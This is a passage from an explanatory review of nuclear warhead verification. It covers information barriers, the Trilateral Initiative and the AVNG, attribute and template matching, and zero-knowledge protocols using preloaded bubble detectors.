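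An inspector could try to rule out a hidden function by looking inside the chips. Kowitt and colleagues note that a digital device is likely to contain circuits with millions of components about 50 nanometres across, far too small for X-ray imaging to resolve. An inspector could grind a chip down and examine each layer under a stronger microscope, but that destroys the chip, and the chip in the next device may be different.

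Testing a chip from outside can also miss a hidden function. Suppose the chip misbehaves only after it receives one particular string of 100 ones and zeros. There are $2^{100}$ possible strings, or roughly $10^{30}$, so an inspector who tried a billion every second would need about 40 trillion years to try them all, while the party that planted the function needs to send only the one that triggers it. Comparing software does not help if the fault is in the circuits that run it.

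In 2016, Scott Kemp and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology judged that there was no accepted method for showing that an information barrier's electronics were free of hidden functions. Ten years later, Kowitt and colleagues still describe the task as beyond current inspection techniques. In *Developing an intrinsically secure information barrier for arms control verification*, Padilla, Siefert and colleagues call the difficulty of building a barrier that an inspector can authenticate the "crux" of warhead verification. How strong this objection is depends on the opponent. Hiding a function in a chip takes far more skill and planning than swapping a circuit board, but states that own nuclear weapons are among the most likely to be capable of both.

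### Choosing copies at random

One response is to build many copies of a device and choose at random which ones to use. Vanier and colleagues suggested this for CIVET's chips. Inspectors would pick some at random from a large batch and test them to destruction. The method also works for complete devices and avoids the problem of classified equipment, because the copies inspectors take apart have never measured a warhead.

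Suppose the inspector's side supplies $n$ copies and the host destroys $n-2$ of them in testing, chosen at random, leaving two for use. If the supplier has altered two copies, the chance that both survive is

$$\frac{2}{n(n-1)}$$

because there are $n(n-1)/2$ possible pairs and only one of them is the altered pair. With ten copies, this comes to about 2 percent. The roles can be reversed, with the host supplying the copies and the inspector testing them.

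The figure is reassuring only if the cheat needs both surviving copies to be altered. If a single altered copy is enough, it survives with probability $2/n$, which is 20 percent for ten copies. Reducing that to 2 percent would take a hundred copies, and the tester would destroy 98 of them.

Both calculations assume that dismantling a device always reveals an alteration. That is reasonable for a swapped board or an added transmitter, but it may not be for a change deep inside a modern chip. Random selection also does not help if every copy has the same hidden function, which could happen if somebody altered the chip's design before the factory made it. The tester could then destroy 98 copies, find nothing, and be left with two that were just as compromised. The parties would also have to guard the chosen copies until the measurement, or someone could alter one after the draw.

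### Simpler and older machines

Another approach is to build a device simple enough for both sides to understand completely. Princeton University researchers took this approach with the Information Barrier Experimental (IBX), which followed earlier prototypes from the United States, the UK–Norway Initiative and the Trilateral Initiative between Russia, the United States and the IAEA. *Nuclear warhead verification* (2021), published by Red Pitaya, which makes the IBX's electronic board, describes a device that takes a coarse gamma-ray spectrum and compares it with a template, much as TRIS did.

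A simple, openly documented device makes it easier for outside experts to find mistakes and for a second country to build its own copy. But a diagram shows only what the designers intended. The IBX uses a modern commercial board, and even complete drawings could not prove that the chips on a given board match them.

In 2019, Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser proposed making the information barrier easier to trust by building it around the kind of processor found in 1980s home computers. Such a processor has far fewer components than a modern one, and they are large enough to examine under a microscope. It is also much less likely to contain a function hidden during manufacture, because its designers had no reason to plan for a warhead inspection decades later. Sastre had given similar advice in 1988, when computers of that period were new. He recommended a "nearly obsolete" machine, reasoning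 that it probably contained no proprietary information, and suggested buying a large stock of identical boards at the start.

Old chips still need checking, because a forger could put a modern circuit inside an old-looking package. Someone would have to open samples and compare them with the original design, and limited supplies make it expensive to destroy many copies in testing. Old chips are also slow and have little memory, so they suit a comparison of 17 numbers better than the detailed calculation that TRADS performed. Kowitt and colleagues have gone further with a circuit of about 500 ordinary analog components and no digital processor, but they concede that somebody could still substitute a malicious part at the factory or in transit. Whatever processor the parties choose, they also have to authenticate the detector, its high-voltage supply and the cables, because a false signal from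 any of these would produce a false result even if the computer worked correctly.

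## Checking agreed attributes and the Trilateral Initiative

Before two governments build an information barrier, they have to agree on what it will report. In the attribute approach, they choose a few unclassified properties that a declared item should have, such as a minimum mass of plutonium, and the device reports yes or no for each. Johnson (2000), in *Attributes and Thresholds in Measurements for Transparency Initiatives*, compared this to the saying that people may as well call something a duck if it looks, walks and quacks like one.

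Johnson, who worked at Los Alamos National Laboratory, set four conditions for a useful attribute. It has to help distinguish items an agreement covers from items it doesn't. A detector has to be able to measure it in a reasonable time. Negotiators have to be able to discuss it, which rules out any property whose existence is secret. The measurement should also collect as little other information as possible.

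Each attribute also needs a threshold, the number that separates yes from no. Johnson left the negotiators to decide whether they would rather risk rejecting genuine items or accepting false ones.

### How the device measures plutonium

A germanium detector can show that plutonium is present by finding several of its characteristic gamma rays together. The American device that Johnson described looked for three, at energies near 345, 645 and 658 kiloelectronvolts.

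The same detector measured the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239, which is low in weapons-grade material. It used only gamma rays between 630 and 670 kiloelectronvolts. Rays this close in energy lose about the same share of their intensity on the way out, so the ratio needs little correction for the material around the plutonium. But these rays are weak, and in the time available the measured ratio could be wrong by about 10 percent. This error mattered little because the threshold was 0.1, while the ratio is about 0.25 in reactor-grade plutonium and well below 0.1 in American weapons plutonium. The threshold was chosen partly for diplomatic reasons. The United States had published its definition of weapons-grade plutonium, but Russia regarded its own as sensitive, so the Americans chose a number that was not tied to either definition.

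For mass, the usual instrument is a neutron multiplicity counter, which surrounds the container with neutron detectors. When a plutonium-240 nucleus splits spontaneously, it usually releases two or three neutrons at once. Other reactions release them one at a time, for example when an alpha particle from the plutonium strikes oxygen. Some neutrons also split other plutonium nuclei, which enlarges the bursts. The counter records how often neutrons arrive singly, in pairs and in triples. From these three rates, an analyst can calculate three unknowns: the mass of plutonium-240, the proportion of neutrons from the other reactions, and the enlargement of the bursts. The gamma-ray measurement supplies the fraction of the plutonium that is plutonium-240, and the total mass follows:

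$$m_{\text{Pu}} = \frac{m_{240}}{f_{240}}$$

If the counter measures 120 grams of plutonium-240 and the gamma rays show that this isotope makes up 6 percent of the plutonium, the item contains 2 kilograms of plutonium in total. (The full calculation also allows for plutonium-238 and plutonium-242, which also split spontaneously.) Neutrons escape from deep inside the metal much more easily than gamma rays do, so this method is much less prone to the error that affected TRADS when the plutonium was thick.

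### The plutonium that ordinary inspections could not cover

The largest attempt to use attributes was the Trilateral Initiative, which the United States, Russia and the IAEA began in September 1996. Both countries had more weapons plutonium than they needed, and wanted to show that the excess would never return to weapons. The United States had already placed 2 tonnes of plutonium and 10 tonnes of highly enriched uranium under IAEA inspection in 1993. But it could have withdrawn them at any time, according to *The Trilateral Initiative* by Thomas Shea, who ran the IAEA's office for the project throughout its six years.

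In ordinary inspections, IAEA inspectors measure nuclear material without restriction and take samples. They could not do that with plutonium still in the form of weapon parts. The two countries could have melted down and processed the parts first, but Shea (2001) warned in *Report on the Trilateral Initiative* that the material might not be ready for inspection for decades.

The parties considered four levels of ambition:

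1. accept only material that no longer had any secret properties;
2. accept material in secret forms, without trying to show that it was a warhead or part of one;
3. confirm that items were warheads or particular components, down to the model;
4. follow warheads from the moment they left their missiles or aircraft.

The parties chose the second option. Cliff, Elbahtimy and Persbo report in *Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* that the parties thought that accepting only unclassified material was too modest, and that confirming or tracking warheads was too great a security and proliferation risk. So the most developed international project in this field deliberately did not try to confirm warheads.

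The Initiative also did not specify how much plutonium would be submitted for inspection. In a separate agreement in 2000, the Plutonium Management and Disposition Agreement, the United States and Russia each committed to dispose of 34 tonnes of weapons plutonium, and Shea expected most of it to come under the Initiative's inspections. Inspections were to begin at a new storage facility at Mayak in Russia and a store at the Savannah River site in South Carolina.

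To decide how many containers to check, the working group assumed that losing about 1 percent of the stock could be strategically important. In a store of 1,000 equal containers, that means catching at least one of ten false containers, which would take 259 random tests, as in the earlier sampling example.

### Three attributes and a specification

The working group first looked for a measurement that would reveal no secrets even if inspectors saw all the data. It found none, so it chose to check three attributes from behind an information barrier. The container had to hold plutonium, the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 had to be below 0.1, and the mass had to exceed a threshold that the parties would set for each facility. The group did no comparable work on uranium.

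*Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium* (Langner, Hsue and colleagues, 2001) describes the device that experts from all three parties specified, an attribute verification system using neutrons and gamma rays (AVNG). It would measure neutrons and gamma rays at the same time, so that its computers held secret data for as short a time as possible. The computers would have no hard drives, and their programs would be stored in read-only memory.

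The experts also kept the security circuits separate from the measuring equipment, connected only through the power supply, so the detectors and computers should work the same way whether the item was secret or not. An inspector who saw correct readings from an unclassified sample could then have more confidence in the lights that came on for a secret one. For this to hold, the inspector would still have to establish that the circuits were separate in the device the host actually used.

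Calibration was also difficult. Inspectors normally calibrate an instrument on samples from the stock they are checking, after verifying those samples themselves. Doing that here would have revealed classified information, so the device had to be calibrated with unclassified samples that might be quite unlike the weapon components it would measure. Langner and colleagues suggested using computer simulations to help make up for the lack of representative samples.

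American scientists showed a first prototype at Los Alamos in June 1999. Some of its faults appeared only in secure mode, so the team considered giving the host a private display of error codes. A one-way connection would assure the inspector that the host was not using the display to interfere.

The parties never finished deciding how the IAEA would authenticate the equipment. If the agency built the devices, the two governments might need 18 months to review them. Mayhew adds in *Verification Is Possible* that a government might reject a device without giving a reason, or fail to return it. Cliff and colleagues report that the working group preferred to have the states build several copies, with the IAEA taking one away to examine and sealing the others.

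### The demonstration at Los Alamos

Los Alamos held a second demonstration, the Fissile Material Transparency Technology Demonstration, on 16 August 2000, separately from the Initiative. The United States was helping to pay for the store at Mayak, and Congress wanted assurance that the plutonium there would come from dismantled weapons. Radiation measurements do not directly show plutonium's history, so the demonstration used six attributes that together would suggest an intact weapon component.

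| Attribute | Threshold | Reason for including it |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium present | Characteristic gamma rays clearly visible | A plutonium component must contain plutonium |
| Isotopic ratio | Plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 below 0.1 | Excludes reactor-grade material |
| Mass | More than 500 grams | Excludes small pieces |
| Age | Produced before 1 January 1997 | A separate agreement kept later plutonium out of weapons |
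| No oxide | Neutrons and gamma rays do not together indicate oxide | Weapon components are metal |
| Symmetry | No group of neutron detectors more than 15 percent from the average of all eight | Excludes loose scrap |

The 500-gram threshold came from a declassified statement that every American pit (the core component of a warhead) that contains plutonium has at least 500 grams of it. The plutonium's age meant the time since its last chemical purification, as *Results of Gamma-Ray Measurements from a Recent Demonstration for Russian Technical Experts* explains.

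Some of these tests were less direct than their names suggest. No radiation measurement proves that plutonium of unknown shape is metal, so the device checked instead for signs of oxide, namely extra neutrons and a particular gamma ray. Both signs are ambiguous, because other light elements can produce the neutrons and nitrogen can produce the gamma ray. The designers had to set the thresholds by measuring real samples. They also wanted to detect gallium, which manufacturers add to plutonium metal to stabilise it, but gave up when their equipment could not find it reliably even in samples known to contain it.

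As Russian officials watched, the Americans first measured two unclassified samples, an asymmetrical array of metal plates and 1.5 kilograms of plutonium oxide, with all the data on display. They then closed the barrier and measured a real pit. The Russians chose the oxide for a second measurement, with the barrier closed, to see whether the results stayed the same. *The Fissile Material Transparency Technology Demonstration (FMTTD)* (2001) reports that the device confirmed the pit's declared characteristics without releasing classified information.

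This was good evidence that a barrier could protect a real weapon component. It was weaker evidence about detecting cheating, because the Americans had built the device and supplied every item, and nobody tried to deceive the visitors.

### A draft treaty that nobody signed

By late 2001, the Initiative's model verification agreement was in its ninth draft. Each country would choose what to submit but could not take it back for military use. Inspections would be compulsory, and IAEA monitoring could end only under set conditions, for example if the submitted plutonium had become practically impossible to recover.

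The agreement also had to cover the plutonium's conversion into reactor fuel. The sealed containers would enter a conversion plant, and inspectors would monitor everything that crossed its perimeter. Once a year they would go inside to check that weapon parts were not accumulating, under managed access, which limits what visitors can see and measure. The material would leave in unclassified form, so the IAEA could then measure it in the ordinary way.

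The parties disagreed about what made disposal irreversible. One option in the parallel talks on the 34 tonnes was to seal the plutonium in glass with highly radioactive waste. According to Mayhew, Russian experts thought this too easy to undo, while the Americans thought the radiation would deter anyone from trying. Cliff and colleagues point out that the parties had also not settled what would happen if a container failed the test.

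No one had agreed to pay for verification either. In 1999 the IAEA's director general listed five funding options, ranging from voluntary contributions to a special fund outside the regular budget. An unofficial estimate put the cost of verification at $10 million a year. Shea put the cost of disposing of the plutonium far higher, at $6.6 billion for the United States and about $2 billion for Russia.

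The Initiative seems to have stopped for reasons other than money. Cliff and colleagues describe a more basic disagreement about what each country would submit. The United States wanted both countries to submit similar amounts of plutonium in similar forms. It planned to submit whole pits, but Russia wanted to melt its pits into two-kilogram balls first. Russia's representative on the IAEA's board tried and failed to get Moscow's permission to negotiate an agreement. The Bush and Putin administrations were less interested than their predecessors, and Shea says the separate plutonium agreement had drawn attention away from the Initiative. In Mayhew's view, calling the project a feasibility study had made it easy to abandon.

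On 16 September 2002 the three parties declared that the working group's task "has been fulfilled", in a joint statement reprinted by the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group. In its final report, the group said it had found no technical problem that would prevent the IAEA from carrying out the verification. That was optimistic, since the AVNG did not yet exist and Shea had called equipment authentication the agency's most challenging task less than a year earlier. The legal work may have lasted better. Rockwood, a former IAEA lawyer, argued in 2014 that the model agreement could still serve as the basis for new ones.

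### The AVNG runs at last

Russian and American weapons laboratories continued the work without the IAEA. VNIIEF, a Russian weapons laboratory in the closed city of Sarov, built the AVNG under an American contract and demonstrated it over three days in June 2009. *AVNG System Demonstration* (Kondratov, Livke and colleagues, 2010) describes the demonstration. The mass threshold was now 2 kilograms.

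The American observers could not enter the room, so they sat in a conference room elsewhere on the site, followed the measurements by telephone each morning and watched the video in the afternoon. To check that the video was genuine, they gave the Russians unpredictable objects to show on camera, such as an airline baggage tag, and asked the operators to smile and wave at particular moments. They once chose which plutonium sample would be measured next.

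Kondratov and colleagues report that the device gave the right answers throughout. A 3.5-kilogram sample with an isotopic ratio of 0.07 passed on all three attributes. The device also responded correctly to one-kilogram samples, which were below the mass threshold, and to a decoy that emitted neutrons and gamma rays but contained no plutonium. When the operators opened a door during a secure measurement, cut the power or pressed the emergency stop, the system shut down as designed.

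No secret item was measured. For the secure measurement, the Russians filled in a groove that marked one container as unclassified, so that the system treated an unclassified sample as secret. The laboratories had made a two-kilogram sample with a ratio of 0.10, exactly on both thresholds, but Kondratov and colleagues list no measurement of it during the visit. *Testing the AVNG* records that the laboratory had tested the thresholds beforehand. Mayhew notes that the IAEA would still have to authenticate the system for itself.

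### What can pass the test

The main weakness of checking agreed attributes is that an object can pass every check without being a warhead. All three lights correctly turned green for the 3.5-kilogram sample at Sarov, which was a laboratory reference material and not part of a weapon.

Checking more attributes makes a false item harder to prepare, but not necessarily much harder. A plain 600-gram ball of old weapons-grade plutonium metal would meet all six thresholds from the Los Alamos demonstration. Inspectors also could not tell from these attributes whether the metal came from a dismantled pit or had never been in a weapon. If Russia had melted its pits as planned, the six tests could not have given Congress the assurance it wanted about the plutonium's origin.

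A cheating host that knows the threshold also knows how much plutonium it can remove. Suppose each component contains 4 kilograms, the declassified figure for a hypothetical weapon. With a 500-gram threshold, the host could keep almost 3.5 kilograms from each component and still pass. Over 1,000 components, it could keep nearly 3.5 tonnes, enough for about 870 more of the hypothetical weapons. A two-kilogram threshold would reduce that to just under 2 tonnes. Random sampling would not help, because every depleted component would pass. The parties could raise the threshold further, but it has to stay below the plutonium mass of the lightest genuine component without revealing that mass.

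This was less serious for the Initiative's purpose, which was to remove plutonium from military use, because a kilogram from a laboratory could make a weapon just as a kilogram from a pit could. A host that held some back would also eventually get credit for less, because the IAEA would measure the plutonium fully when it left the conversion plant. But Shea expected the 34 tonnes on each side to need about 20 years of processing and irradiation, and until then inspectors would know only that each container they tested held more than the minimum.

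Attributes also have a practical advantage over templates, because nobody has to find and authenticate a reference item first and the same device can test components of different designs. Shea gives the difficulty of authenticating templates as one reason the Initiative did not try to confirm warheads.

A treaty on warheads would need more than the Initiative's three attributes. A warhead whose only nuclear material was uranium would fail the first test, and a bare lump of plutonium could pass all three. *Concepts for the Measurements Subsystems of the Third Generation Attributes Measurement System* (2012) describes a system American laboratories were designing that would also measure highly enriched uranium and high explosive. A host could still put explosive around a reduced amount of plutonium, so the parties would need evidence of where the object had come from or a closer comparison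 with a real warhead.

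## Matching a warhead against a template

In template matching, the two sides measure the radiation from a warhead they already accept as genuine, then test whether other objects give off nearly the same radiation. The recorded pattern is the template. The comparison works without calculating how much plutonium is inside, and it does not use the thresholds that let depleted plutonium components pass the Trilateral Initiative's attribute tests. According to the National Research Council's *Monitoring Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials* (2005), the United States and Russia have used gamma-ray templates for decades to identify their own weapons. The Russian term is "radiation passports".

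### From the reference item to a match

Fetter and Cochran, two of the scientists who measured the *Slava*'s warhead, later proposed a complete procedure in *Verifying the Authenticity of Nuclear Warheads Without Revealing Sensitive Design Information* (1991). The host would list every site where it keeps warheads of a given type. Inspectors would visit several sites at short notice, pick perhaps ten warheads at random and send them in sealed containers to the dismantlement plant. There each warhead would rotate on a turntable, so that nobody had to reproduce its exact orientation, while germanium detectors at different heights recorded its gamma rays. A computer would store the average count for each gamma-ray line, compare later warheads with these averages, and report only whether they differed significantly.

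The National Research Council published results from TRIS, the Sandia device that compares gamma rays in a few broad energy groups. A score near 1 means the object and the template differ by no more than expected from chance.

| Object | Template A | Template B | Template C | Template D | Template E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon A | 0.8 | 92 | 32 | 7.7 | 42 |
| Weapon B | 496 | 0.8 | 140 | 336 | 491 |
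| Weapon C | 63 | 43 | 0.9 | 34 | 128 |
| Weapon D | 11 | 102 | 26 | 0.6 | 46 |
| Weapon E | 55 | 174 | 86 | 31 | 1.0 |
| Secondary of weapon E alone | 27 | 156 | 77 | 22 | 6.4 |

Every correct pairing scored 1.0 or less, so a limit of 2 or 3 separates them from the rest. The lowest score among the incorrect pairings was 6.4, for the secondary (the fusion stage) of weapon E, measured without the plutonium pit and compared with the complete weapon. All the items tested were ordinary weapons and components, none of them built to get a low score.

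An outside neutron source can trigger fission in a warhead that contains only uranium, producing a stronger signal than the uranium's own gamma rays. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's Nuclear Material Identification System uses this method, and in a blind test it correctly distinguished 16 types of weapon and component. Yan and Glaser noted that it apparently had no information barrier.

### How close is close enough

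A match is a statistical decision. Glaser and colleagues divided the gamma rays into 12 energy bands and calculated

$$\chi^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{12} \frac{(N_i - T_i)^2}{T_i}$$

where $N_i$ is the number of gamma rays counted in band $i$ and $T_i$ is the number in the template. Random variation alone pushes the total above 30 about once in 1,000 measurements, so they used 30 as an example of a limit. A 4.5-kilogram plutonium ball passed easily in all 100 of their trials, but this was the same ball each time, and two warheads of the same type are never quite identical.

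A stricter limit catches more hoaxes but rejects more genuine warheads. Fetter and Cochran found rejecting one genuine warhead in 100 unacceptable, because dismantling 1,000 warheads would produce about ten false accusations. They expected the superpowers to dismantle 10,000 to 50,000 warheads, and suggested a false-alarm rate of one in a million. At that rate, the chance of a false alarm during the campaign is 1 to 5 percent.

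The price is a larger discrepancy that can slip through. If all the gamma-ray lines differ from the template by the same fraction $d$, Fetter and Cochran's method puts the limit at about

$$d \approx \sqrt{\frac{\chi^2_{\max}}{nN}\left(1 + \frac{1}{m}\right)}$$

where $\chi^2_{\max}$ is the highest score that passes, $n$ is the number of lines, $N$ is the count in each line and $m$ is the number of reference warheads. With four lines, 1,000 counts in each and ten references, a false-alarm rate of one in 100 gives a limit of 6 percent. At one in a million it rises to 9.6 percent. (Fetter and Cochran print "less than 1 percent" for this case, apparently because they left out the square root.) Counting ten times as long brings it down to 3 percent.

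The parties could also repeat the test. *Authenticating Nuclear Warheads With High Confidence* (Kütt, Philippe and colleagues, 2014) starts with a test that passes 95 percent of genuine items and 5 percent of fakes. Inspectors then accept an item after three passes and reject it after four failures. A genuine item needs 3.2 tests on average, the chance of rejecting it is below one in 1,000, and the chance of accepting a fake is below one in 100. For a fake that passes half the time, the average rises to about 18 tests. The calculation covers only random errors, and a genuine warhead that differs from the reference will tend to fail every time.

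Such differences have several causes:

- **Manufacturing.** The main gamma ray from uranium-235 travels only 0.36 millimetres on average through uranium before the metal absorbs or scatters it. An extra 0.025 millimetres of uranium therefore removes about 7 percent of these rays. Fetter and Cochran were told that American workshops typically machined heavy-metal parts to within one or two times that thickness, and that a warhead might have five or six such layers.
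- **Composition and age.** The share of plutonium-240 might range from 3 to 6 percent or more between warheads of one type. Plutonium-241 has a half-life of 14 years and decays into americium, which has gamma rays of its own, so the pattern changes in storage. Fetter and Cochran would have used only the lines from uranium-235 and plutonium-239, which stay almost constant. A detector that sorts gamma rays into broad bands cannot separate them so neatly.
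- **The detector.** Its response drifts, so operators have to recalibrate it. Glaser and colleagues wrapped theirs in welding rods containing thorium, which emits a gamma ray of known energy. They noted that a host might hide another source nearby to upset the calibration.

The parties have to widen the tolerance to allow for all this. A dishonest host could try to widen it further by supplying badly matched reference warheads, so that the computer would accept large differences. Fetter and Cochran proposed comparing every subgroup of the references with the rest and alerting the inspector if any subgroup stood out.

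The most important number here is how much real warheads of one type vary, and it is not public. Fetter and Cochran believed a tolerance below 10 percent was achievable for warheads containing plutonium, but had no data to test this. More than twenty years later, Tewell wrote that researchers still needed a large population of like and unlike items before they could say what tolerance was achievable.

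### Keeping the template secret and unchanged

An attribute device can erase its data after each measurement, but a template has to last as long as the inspections do. An inspector who could read the template might learn the warhead's design, and a host who could alter it could make it match a fake warhead.

The National Research Council described a safe with two combinations, one held by each side, and an encryption key split in the same way. Alternatively, the host could keep the template and the device could display the template's hash, a short value of the kind Sandia used to check the software in TRIS. The inspector would write down the hash when the two sides made the template and check that it matched at every later inspection. A hash used this way is a cryptographic commitment, because it binds the host to the data without revealing them.

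Glaser and colleagues put the template on a punched card, which a simple electromechanical device can read. The template has only twelve numbers, so an inspector might guess likely values, hash each guess and look for a match. The card therefore also carries 208 bits that the host chooses arbitrarily, which makes guessing infeasible. If the host later agrees to reveal part of the template, it can cover the card with a mask that has holes over that part. One mask would show the count in the band dominated by thorium, so the inspector could check that the calibration was plausible.

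The two sides could instead keep the reference warhead itself and measure it again at each inspection. They would then have no secret data to store, but they would have to guard a nuclear weapon for the life of the treaty.

### The same hoax under both methods

In *Technologies and procedures for verifying warhead status and dismantlement*, Garwin imagined a host whose warheads each contain 6 kilograms of plutonium. The host secretly rebuilds them with 4 kilograms each and keeps the rest, so every two it rebuilds leave enough plutonium for a third 4-kilogram weapon.

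Every rebuilt warhead would pass an attribute test whose threshold had to admit genuine 4-kilogram designs.

A template made from an untouched 6-kilogram warhead could expose the change. If the gamma-ray counts also fell by a third, the rebuilt warhead would score about 580 against a limit of 33, with the same four lines, 1,000 counts and ten references as before. But the TRADS measurements on thick plutonium showed that the counts need not fall in proportion to the mass. A host that took metal from the inside of a thick component might reduce the counts by only 5 percent. That would add about 10 to the score, and the warhead would probably pass. Collecting a hundred times as many counts would expose it, unless genuine warheads also vary by 5 percent.

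Passive gamma-ray templates are therefore harder to fool than attributes, but some removals could still go undetected. In *Low-resolution gamma-ray spectrometry for an information barrier*, Göttsche, Schirm and Glaser (2016) warned that earlier template systems might miss some relevant ways of cheating, and proposed checking three signatures of each item together. In *On Attributes and Templates for Identification of Nuclear Weapons in Arms Control*, Kane, Lemley and colleagues (2000) suggested moving a detector with a narrow field of view along the warhead. A host trying to cheat would then have to imitate the position and size of the components as well as their gamma rays. These dimensions would be hard to use in an attribute test, because the parties would have to discuss secret numbers to set a threshold. With a template, they need to agree only on how to make the comparison.

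The table follows Yan and Glaser's review, with some details from the National Research Council.

| | Attributes | Templates |
|---|---|---|
| Resistance to hoaxes | Lower, because the limits must admit every genuine design | Higher, because each type has its own narrow tolerance |
| Warhead type | Cannot identify it | Can identify it, except between nearly identical designs |
| Reference item | None | At least one genuine item of each type |
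| Secret data | Can be erased after each measurement | Template or reference item must be kept between inspections |
| Best suited to | Items of different types with similar features | Many items of the same type |

If a treaty limits particular weapons, a template's sensitivity to warhead type matters because it stops a host from handing over an obsolete warhead in place of a modern one. According to Yan and Glaser, research still moved towards attributes in the 1990s, partly because of the planned store at Mayak and partly because the secrecy problems with templates remained unsolved.

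### Proving that the first warhead is real

A match proves only that two objects are alike. If Garwin's host had also removed 2 kilograms from the reference warhead, every rebuilt warhead would match it. Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues (2015) pointed out in *Report on a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Tabletop Exercise* that all the items a host had ever declared could be identical and still be equivalent to an empty container. Inspectors therefore need other evidence that the reference is genuine.

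The usual proposal is to take the reference warhead from a deployed missile. A state relies on its deployed weapons to deter attack, so it has a strong reason to keep them real. It might still plant a fake on one missile for inspectors to find, so Marleau and colleagues recommended choosing several warheads at random from a large force and comparing them. If one missile in ten carried a fake, a single random choice would have a 10 percent chance of picking a fake. Ten choices would have a 65 percent chance of including at least one, but it would probably stand out from the others. For an even chance that all ten were fake, the state would need fakes on 93 percent of its missiles, which would largely disarm it.

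This argument assumes that the inspectors choose at random, that the host has no time to rearrange its missiles, and that nobody swaps a warhead on the way to the detector. It also assumes that warheads of that type are deployed. Retired warheads and many tactical weapons are in storage, where a fake does not reduce the host's readiness. The National Research Council considered having the host present several items and letting inspectors choose one, but called this less satisfactory.

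For stored warheads, the parties could use provenance, meaning evidence of where an item has been. Serial numbers, maintenance records and transfer documents might link a warhead in a bunker to a missile that once carried it. This assumes that the records are genuine and belong to the object in the container. A host that planned years ahead to cheat could forge the records, or keep genuine ones and attach them to a fake warhead. Seals and monitoring can protect an item's history only from the day they begin.

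Inspectors could also compare many items with one another instead of relying on a single trusted reference. Kane and colleagues suggested deriving the template statistically from a large number of stored warheads, all declared to be the same type. In *Designing Protocols for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, Philippe, Barak and Glaser calculated that one version of this approach, using a zero-knowledge proof, would have a 96 percent chance of catching a host that hid a single fake among 25 items. But comparison only detects items that differ from the rest, so it works only if most of them are genuine. A host that removed the same amount of plutonium from every item would pass. The comparison would be much stronger if the group included weapons that the host was keeping in service, because the host would then have to weaken those as well.

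In the published version of their review, Yan and Glaser note that even without a trusted reference, inspectors can use templates to confirm that a set of items is identical, or that an item is the same one after a period in storage. That would be enough to track an item from one site to another, but not to show that it was a warhead in the first place.

The National Research Council suggested checking the reference's attributes as some protection against a fake. This would rule out an empty container or a lump of reactor-grade plutonium, but not Garwin's 4-kilogram warhead. The check helps most when the reference comes from storage and inspectors have little other evidence.

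Of these proposals, only random selection from deployed weapons means that a host would weaken its own security by supplying a false reference. Under a treaty, inspectors could use this method to build templates for the types still in service, then apply those templates to stored warheads of the same types. For a type no longer in service, they would have to rely on records, comparisons and attributes, and a host that had prepared its fakes early enough might pass all three checks.

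## The zero-knowledge protocol with preloaded neutron detectors

Template matching needs a device that both sides trust with secret data. In 2012 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a way to compare warheads without recording that data, based on zero-knowledge proofs from cryptography. The host preloads each detector with a neutron count hidden from the inspector, chosen so that measuring a genuine warhead brings the total to a number both sides already know.

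### Proofs that reveal nothing else

Most proofs reveal more than the truth of the claim. For example, writing down a number's factors proves that it is not prime, but also reveals the factors. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1989), in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems*, showed that some claims can be proved without revealing anything except that they are true. In their proofs, the verifier sends unpredictable challenges, and a prover making a false claim will eventually answer one wrongly.

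*Physical Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Physical Properties* (Fisch, Freund and Naor, 2014) gives an example of a zero-knowledge proof. Alice says she can taste the difference between Coke and Pepsi. Bob tosses a coin to decide which to pour, and Alice names the drink. If she is guessing, her chance of ten correct answers in a row is 1 in 1,024. Bob becomes convinced that she can tell the drinks apart without learning how she does it.

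This simple version has a flaw, because Bob could hand Alice a cup of Sprite and learn something new from her answer. Goldwasser and colleagues noticed the same weakness in their number puzzle, where the verifier could submit a number of its choosing and learn about it from the prover's answer. They therefore required that a zero-knowledge proof reveal nothing extra even to a verifier who breaks the rules. To check this, they ask whether the verifier could have produced everything it sees on its own, assuming only that the claim is true. Bob could have written down Alice's answers in advance when he follows the rules, since he knows what he poured, but not when he pours Sprite.

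In *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity*, Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson proved that if secure encryption exists, every claim with a proof that a computer can check quickly also has a zero-knowledge proof. This result covers a wide range of mathematical statements, but "this container holds a warhead" is a claim about a physical object, so researchers had to invent a physical procedure for it.

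### Marbles and buckets

*Information Analysis Technologies, Techniques and Methods for Safeguards, Nonproliferation and Arms Control* (2014), a volume of workshop papers from the Institute of Nuclear Materials Management, gives the simplest illustration of the procedure. Alice has two cups with the same number of marbles and wants to prove that they match without revealing the number. If each cup holds 37, she puts 63 marbles in each of two buckets, out of Bob's sight. Bob decides which cup to pour into which bucket, then counts 100 marbles in each bucket. Because Alice always preloads enough marbles to bring the total to 100, the count doesn't reveal how many were in the cups.

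Suppose the cups hold 37 and 30. Alice can prepare buckets of 63 and 70 and hope that Bob pairs each bucket with the cup that brings its total to 100. Half the time he won't, and he will count 93 in one bucket and 107 in the other. If they play five rounds with fresh buckets, her chance of escaping detection in all five is 1 in 32.

Glaser and colleagues had used a different version in 2012. Alice prepared ten pairs of buckets, with the same large random number of marbles in both buckets of a pair. Bob checked nine of the pairs, and they poured the cups into the tenth. Fisch and colleagues found that this version leaks a little information. If Alice draws her random numbers from 0 to 999 and each cup holds 40 marbles, Bob's totals range from 40 to 1,039. If he sees a total of 45, he knows that the cup holds at most 45 marbles, and after enough rounds he can work out how many it holds.

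They fixed this by having Alice prepare two pairs of buckets for each random number $r$, one with $r$ marbles in each bucket and one with $r + 1{,}000$. She uses whichever pair will have between 1,000 and 1,999 marbles in each bucket after the cups are added. As long as each cup holds fewer than 1,000 marbles, every total in that range is equally likely.

### From marbles to neutrons

In the warhead protocol, neutrons correspond to the marbles and bubble detectors to the buckets. A bubble detector is a tube of clear gel containing thousands of tiny droplets of superheated liquid. A fast neutron that strikes a droplet can turn it into a visible bubble, which stays in the gel, so the number of bubbles records how many neutrons have passed through. The host can add bubbles beforehand by exposing the tube to a neutron source. The tube contains no electronics in which someone could hide a function.

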